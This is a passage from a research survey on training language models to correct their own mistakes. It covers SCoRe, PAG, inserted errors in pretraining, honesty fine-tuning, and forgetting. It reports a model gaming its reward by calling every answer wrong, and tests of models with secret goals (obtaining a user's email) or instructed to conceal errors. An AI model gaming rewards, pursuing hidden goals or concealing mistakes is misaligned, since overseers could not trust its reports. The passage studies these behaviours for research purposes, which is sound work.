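SCoRe's final answers were 2.8 and 2.3 points better than the first answers of a model trained on one attempt, close to the 2.6 points in the original work. But plain training on two attempts did just as well. With plain training, the Qwen model soon stopped changing most of its answers, a form of collapse that SCoRe only partly prevented. Changing answers more often did not lead to better final answers, so how often a model changes its answer is a poor substitute for its fix and break rates.

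PAG, short for Policy as Generative Verifier, adds a step in which the model judges its first answer. The model writes a second answer only if it judges the first to be wrong. During training, the verifier scores the judgment as well as the answers. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer regardless of its judgment, it quickly collapsed.

As in SCoRe, each part of the output earns only its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues also credited the judgment with rewards for the second answer, the model began to call every answer wrong, because a second answer gave it another chance to earn a reward.

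After PAG training, the Qwen model recognized 65.8% of its wrong answers, up from 4.4%. Some of this rise may come from formatting. The untrained model's judgments were right only 30.3% of the time, worse than guessing, so many of its replies may have contained no readable verdict.

Recognition also improved far more than correction did. Out of 100 problems, the trained model got about 38 wrong and flagged 25 of those, along with 5 or 6 of its right answers. Accuracy then rose by only 3 points. The model therefore fixed only 3 of the 25 mistakes it flagged if it spoiled none of its right answers, and fewer than 9 even if it spoiled every right answer it had flagged.

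Abbasloo and Cheng trained their own version of SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They then tested whether the models would keep a right answer when Gemini-3.8-flash argued against it, giving every model the same first answers and objections. Qwen kept 30.6% of the right answers before training and 26.9% after SCoRe. It accepted nearly all the valid objections both before and after training, so it was mostly giving in to arguments whether or not they were valid.

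This test is harsher than SCoRe's own, in which the model is told only that there might be an error. When Abbasloo and Cheng had untrained Qwen review its answers, it kept them 95% of the time. Their SCoRe run for Qwen was also shorter, at 250 steps compared with the 3,000 Kumar and colleagues used for mathematics. But a low break rate after one mild instruction does not mean that a model will keep its right answers in general.

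The Self-Disagreement method has the model answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, and then judge the objection before answering again. The reward depends on both answers and the judgment, with equal penalties for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a valid objection. Training excludes the text of the objection, so the model has no incentive to write weak objections. After this training, Qwen kept 78.0% of its right answers when Gemini objected to them, but it accepted only 73.4% of Gemini's valid objections, down from 97.0%.

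Here too, most of the benefit seems to come from not losing right answers. Before training, Qwen's accuracy fell from 53.3% on the first answer to 50.0% on the second, after it responded to its own objections. After training, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 55.9%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 19.9% before training and rose from 36.9% to 37.8% afterward. The objections no longer do much harm after training, but the second answers are hardly more accurate than the first.

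Other recent methods differ mainly in how they share the reward among attempts. *Learning to Correct* (2026) lets a run stop early, so fewer runs reach the later attempts. It compares each attempt only with others at the same stage, then weights that attempt by its estimated contribution to eventual success. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) presents CoCoS, which trains small models on both attempts. The paper compares CoCoS with a version that trains only the second attempt after a fixed first response.

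### Correction within one long answer

Reasoning models usually learn from a single long answer instead of separate attempts. Interest in this approach grew quickly after DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The main reward depends on the final answer, and the model is not told to check its work. It can still learn to correct itself, because corrections along the way make a right final answer more likely.

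Suppose a model has just written a wrong sum. A quarter of the time it writes "Wait" next, and it then reaches the right answer in 60% of cases. When it carries on without writing "Wait", it reaches the right answer in only 20% of cases. Over many samples, training will make "Wait" more probable at that point relative to carrying on, although nobody has labeled the sum as wrong. The wrong sum itself becomes less probable, because answers that contain it succeed less often than answers with the right sum.

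The incentive is the same as in plain training on two attempts. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model corrected a mistake or never made one, and the model gets fewer chances to practice correcting mistakes as it makes fewer of them.

After a reasoning model reaches an answer, its further reflection mostly confirms that answer. Kang and colleagues found this both in models trained directly by reinforcement learning and in models trained to imitate them. The models also rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where checks might have been more useful. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly describes reflections that only affirm a correct answer the model has already given.

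Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from such text. They built six training sets with equal numbers of tokens by cutting off reasoning models' responses at the first point where an answer appeared, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each set. Models trained on the longest reflections scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes made during later reflection accounted for only 0.3.

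They conclude that reflections in training data mainly improve the first answer. But every training example ended in a correct answer, even those cut off at the first answer, so the reflections showed a model rechecking correct answers rather than fixing wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would learn from real corrections of wrong answers.

These counts exclude mistakes that a model repairs before reaching its first answer, where results are better. In the Qwen3 pilot, which used questions the models could sometimes answer, the untrained models recovered from their own errors about as often as they solved the same questions from the start. However, the smaller Qwen3 models learned largely by imitating stronger ones, so these results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run the cut-and-continue test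 on a model before and after reinforcement learning, using mistakes from both versions.

### What this training requires

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier for every training problem, which is harder to provide outside mathematics and code. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model makes a new first attempt, receives feedback on it, and uses both to make a second attempt. A rule-based check gave a full score to a chart with overlapping text, so the developers added a second model that could penalize such flaws.

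Reinforcement learning also needs many samples. Kumar and colleagues' mathematics run had 3,000 steps with a batch size of 512. If each item in a batch was one pair of attempts, the run used about 1.5 million pairs, or 128 for every training problem. The model has to write all of them during training, because answers prepared in advance would no longer be on-policy.

Finally, the model must sometimes reach a correct answer when it continues from its own flawed text. If it recovers from a mistake only 1% of the time, eight tries will all fail 92% of the time. All eight then get the same score, and there is no success to reinforce. When Yang and colleagues' model continued from its own wrong step, it solved only 29 of their 334 hard problems. On the other 305, reinforcement learning with the same number of tries from the same point would have had no successful correction to learn from.

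## When mistakes from outside work as well or better

SCoRe lost nearly all its gain without newly sampled first attempts, but other experiments got good results with mistakes the trained model had never made. These results depend on what the researchers measured and whose mistakes they used to measure it.

### A few thousand traces from reasoning models

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces, the long written working of reasoning models. He took a 10% sample of the public dataset Mixture-of-Thoughts and kept only traces of up to 1,024 tokens. Mathematical traces are usually longer, so over 98% of his training set came from other subjects. Both the mistakes and the corrections were off-policy. He used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones, and went through the data twice.

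This cut the blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message, by an average of 76.0%. The accuracies before and after fine-tuning were:

| Test set | Error in user's message, before | After | Error in own reply, before | After | Blind spot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (SCLI5) | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 9% |
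| Word problems (GSM8K-SC) | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97% | 35% |
| Harder mathematics (PRM800K-SC) | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 89% | 21% |

The model's accuracy when the error was in its own reply rose by 21 to 48 points, so most of the improvement is real. But on two of the three sets, the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which makes the blind spot look smaller. If its accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2% for the word problems, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

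Since the traces contained almost no mathematics, they probably taught the model a general habit of rechecking, which seems to need little data. DeepSeek trained a model from the same Llama family on 600,000 traces, and its average blind spot was about 77% smaller than that of Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same reduction as Tsui got. But DeepSeek's model corrected 59.9% of the errors in its own replies to word problems, compared with 36.3% for Tsui's. The extra data seems to have improved the model's ability to solve the problems more than its readiness to recheck.

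None of the errors in these tests were the model's own, and Tsui does not report how well the fine-tuned model corrected its own errors. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B caught at most 10.8% of its own uncorrected errors when they appeared in a user's message. If the traces only taught it to check its own replies as readily as a user's messages, the benefit on its own errors might be similarly small. Tsui also does not report a break rate.

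### Inserted errors from the start of training

In *Physics of Language Models*, published five months before DeepSeek's report on R1, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into the data for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from text. The data consisted of word problems generated by a program. All the arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep it easy, so the difficulty was in ordering the steps. For example, if the number of film studios equals the number of daypacks plus the number of backpacks, the model has to work out the numbers of daypacks and backpacks first. The most common mistake was to start on a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on.

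At the start of each sentence in a solution, the program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the model could not yet calculate. It then added a special token meaning "go back", followed by the right step. Ye and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the training data with errors contained fewer problems. In one dataset, the training problems needed at most 15 operations. Accuracy on test problems that needed 23 operations rose from 78% to 94% when the program inserted errors at a rate of 50%.

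They also tried adding the errors later. At an insertion rate of 20%, the average accuracy over all their tests was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 91.8% |
| Pretraining with errors | 96.2% |
| Pretraining without errors, then the smallest LoRA on errors | 85.2% |
| Pretraining without errors, then the best LoRA on errors | 92.9% |
| Pretraining without errors, then full fine-tuning on errors | 96.9% |

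Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, worked as well as pretraining with errors, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore advise against using fine-tuning to teach correction. This advice fits Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, where inserted errors failed, but Tsui's success with LoRA seems to contradict it. The starting models may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction, whereas Llama could already correct most of the errors in a user's word problems, so LoRA only had to bring out an existing ability.

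The ability to recognize mistakes was much easier to add than the ability to correct them. A small classifier, trained on top of a model that had seen no errors, could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the classifier flagged a mistake, Ye and colleagues had the model return to the end of the previous sentence and try again. Retrying raised accuracy on a set of the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining with errors raised it to 95%.

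These models solved the test problems unaided, so any mistakes they corrected were their own. That makes the result more relevant to self-correction than Tsui's, but final accuracy doesn't show whether the models corrected mistakes or avoided them. Models pretrained with a 20% insertion rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Going back that often could explain gains of 10 to 14 points on the hardest medium-level problems, but it doesn't prove that the corrections caused them.

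The setting also suited inserted errors unusually well. The program inserted the type of mistake the models most often made, and the false start ended before any wrong number entered the calculation. Choosing another quantity was easier than redoing a difficult sum.

The errors did not have to be real. In a simpler version, the program took a later step from the same solution and inserted it as a false start, although the model could sometimes have done that step correctly at that point. At an insertion rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5% with these false starts and 94.9% with real errors. At 50%, accuracy with the false starts fell to 74.6%.

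### Admitting wrong answers

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report an honesty experiment in which outside mistakes clearly did better on most tests. It tested whether a model admits a wrong answer, which is closer to recognizing a mistake than to correcting it.

Self-report fine-tuning, a method from *Spilling the Beans*, trains a model on conversations in which it answers a factual question, incorrectly in half of them. The user then asks whether it lied, and the model admits a wrong answer or stands by a right one. Models trained this way become more honest in quite different situations, such as when someone asks whether they are pursuing a hidden goal.

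Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the source of the wrong answers matters:

1. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, ten times.
2. They kept the questions that it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time.
3. For one training set, they used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given.
4. For the other, they used wrong options that it had never chosen, called foreign errors here.
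5. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, with the same questions and wording.

The multiple-choice sets had 1,188 examples each, drawn from 594 questions. A second pair of sets, with free-form answers, had 976 examples each.

In one test, the researchers wrote a right or wrong answer into the model's turn and instructed it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked whether the answer had been truthful. Discrimination is the share of wrong answers the model admits minus the share of right answers it disowns, in percentage points. The table includes this test and two others:

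| Measure | Trained on its own errors | Trained on foreign errors |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal | 5 | 48 |
| Rejects wrong answers it never gives | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects wrong answers it does give | 47% | 27% |
| Wrong on facts that GPT-4.1 knew | 11% | 48% |

A score of 5 is no better than the untrained model's. Without the instruction to conceal, all the models readily admitted wrong answers. With only 100 questions, each discrimination score has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, but the 43-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

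Training on foreign errors also worked better in a test less like the training data, in which the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, either to get the user's email address or to send the user to a certain link. The model trained on foreign errors nearly always admitted the goal when asked directly, and was the only model that reliably revealed it when asked open-ended questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that a model believes its own wrong answers, so training on them does not teach it to admit something it knows to be false. To test this, they compared errors that GPT-4.1 made in 13% of its answers with errors it made in 65%, on questions of similar difficulty. Training on either set led to nearly the same results in the secret-goal test, well below those from training on foreign errors. Belief could still matter at the extreme, because foreign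 errors are by design answers that the model believes almost not at all.

The other explanation is that training on its own errors teaches a model only to reject its own answers. If so, the model should have accepted foreign errors, but it rejected 89% of them, the same share as the other model. Chaurasia and colleagues now hypothesize that what transfers is reporting that agrees with the model's beliefs. Foreign errors may also match the tests more closely, because the tests are about deliberate concealment and an answer the model would never give resembles a deliberate lie.

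The most relevant measure for self-correction is how often a model rejects the wrong answers it actually gives. Models trained on their own mistakes rejected 47% of these, compared with 27% for models trained on mistakes from outside. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the post does not include how often the same models rejected their own right answers.

Training on foreign errors also made the model much less accurate. The last row of the table covers free-form questions that untrained GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained on foreign errors got 48% of these wrong, and a model trained by the original recipe got 43% wrong. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use. The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, "essentially 0%" in the summary and 9% in the results, so training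 on the model's own errors raised the error rate by either about 11 points or about 2. Training on foreign errors raised it by much more in either case.

The evidence comes from a forum post that was not peer reviewed, and the experiments used one model and mostly one random seed. Since GPT-4.1 is closed, the researchers could not examine its internals to find the cause.

### Learning to make the mistakes

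The factual errors arose because training rewarded the model for giving wrong answers half the time. A loss mask would normally prevent this, but Chaurasia and colleagues say the method does not work unless the model learns to give the wrong answers. It may therefore be hard to get the benefit without the harm.

Yet Ye and colleagues trained models on data with errors at up to half of the steps, and the models rarely reproduced them, even without a mask. At a 50% insertion rate, average accuracy was 97.5% without a mask and 97.7% with one. This is possible because the program spread its errors over many wrong choices. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones. If half the training examples at that step are wrong, each right continuation appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%. A model that favors the most probable continuation will choose a right one. In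 this data, a retraction also immediately followed every error, whereas in the honesty data the wrong answer was not retracted until the user asked about it.

A model's own errors are less evenly spread than randomly inserted ones. The model may repeat the same wrong move, and training without a mask would then make that move even more likely. Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent gained almost nothing from expert corrections without a mask. Masking is therefore more important for a model's own errors than for random ones. It may also matter more in light fine-tuning, since it raised the average accuracy of Ye and colleagues' smallest LoRA from 85.2% to 90.5%.

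### Forgetting earlier skills

Even when the mistakes are masked during training, learning from the corrections can still harm the model, because fine-tuning on one task can damage skills it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning damage a model's existing skills. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested existing skills such as coding and following instructions. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the existing skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially.

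How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its probabilities on the new task, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model before training. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. A developer can measure it without testing every older skill.

On-policy training keeps this movement small because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9, the smallest possible value for a model that always succeeds. Training only on examples of method B would give a divergence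 of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, although both models would be equally accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from penalizing wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. A method that sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the right ones preserved skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. Off-policy training did not improve when another model's wrong answers were added as negative examples. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Off-policy data therefore need not be harmful if it stays close to what the model would produce.

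The samples may also need to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on correct answers from the untrained model. This still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the new task. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and required less computation than sampling at every step. By the argument about methods A and B, correct answers from the untrained model should have been close to ideal. They may have fallen short because a fixed dataset contains only a few answers to each problem, and the model learns those particular answers too well.

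Later work has questioned the link between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that divergence in outputs does not fully predict forgetting and that damage to a model's internal circuits may help explain it. In its experiments, models learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but their circuits were damaged more.

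On-policy text may not be enough to limit forgetting if an expert supplies the training targets. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives additional forgetting in on-policy self-distillation when the expert shifts probability among equally correct answers, but the proof assumes that forgetting grows with divergence, which is now disputed. In contrast, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a later method by Shenfeld and colleagues that reduced forgetting. In that method, a copy of the model that has seen a demonstration guides the student on the student's own text.

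Another remedy is to mix examples of the old behavior into the training data. In the simplified setting of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning removes the old behavior entirely unless the data includes such examples. If they make up a share λ of the data, the ideal trained model gives the old behavior a probability of λ. The theory assumes that any probability given to the new behavior is taken from the old, so a real model trained on 10% old data would not necessarily lose 90% of its skills. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* points out that the theory also gives reinforcement learning a target that already includes the old behavior, so its comparison of the two methods depends partly on that choice.

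None of these studies trained self-correction, but the Qwen3 pilot's results are consistent with theirs. In the pilot, corrections written with the solution in view did far more damage than unaided recoveries from the same mistakes. A developer who masks the mistakes and wants to preserve the model's skills should therefore worry more about who writes the corrections than about who made the mistakes.

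### Choosing a source of mistakes

A developer can first find out why the model leaves its mistakes uncorrected. In this invented example, the developer collects 200 of them:

1. Present each mistake in a user's message. The model catches 50, so for those it probably lacks only the habit of checking.
2. For the other 150, have the model retry the step from correct working. It reliably succeeds on 60, so the flawed prefix is probably interfering, and practice on its own errors may help.
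3. The model fails the other 90 even from correct working. It needs to learn those steps, and changing the source of the mistakes will not help.

The choice of data then depends on the goal:

| Goal | Mistakes | Corrections | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a general habit of checking | Another model's mistakes in reasoning traces, starting with a few thousand | Already in the traces | Break rate on right answers |
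| Teach correction during pretraining | Inserted errors of a common type, spread over many wrong choices | The next right step of the solution | Accuracy with no errors supplied |
| Repair specific failures | New samples from the current model, with a mask | An expert's, or the model's own after verification | Cut-and-continue test on new mistakes |
| Preserve existing skills | Any source, with a mask | The model's own unaided ones, sampled again for each pass | Older skills before and after training |
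| Audit a copy for hidden goals | Wrong answers the model never gives, without a mask | Admissions of the wrong answer | Honesty in situations unlike the training data |

If the first two steps of the diagnosis both reveal many mistakes, it makes sense to train the habit first, because the traces already exist. That training will change which mistakes the model makes, so the developer should collect the model's own errors only afterward.

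The goals can also conflict, because an expert's corrections may be the only way to repair a failure the model cannot fix itself, but they are more likely than the model's own corrections to damage other skills. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it also kept the model from reaching the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. The developer can instead use expert corrections only for mistakes the model never recovers from in repeated tries, and use the model's own verified recoveries for the rest.
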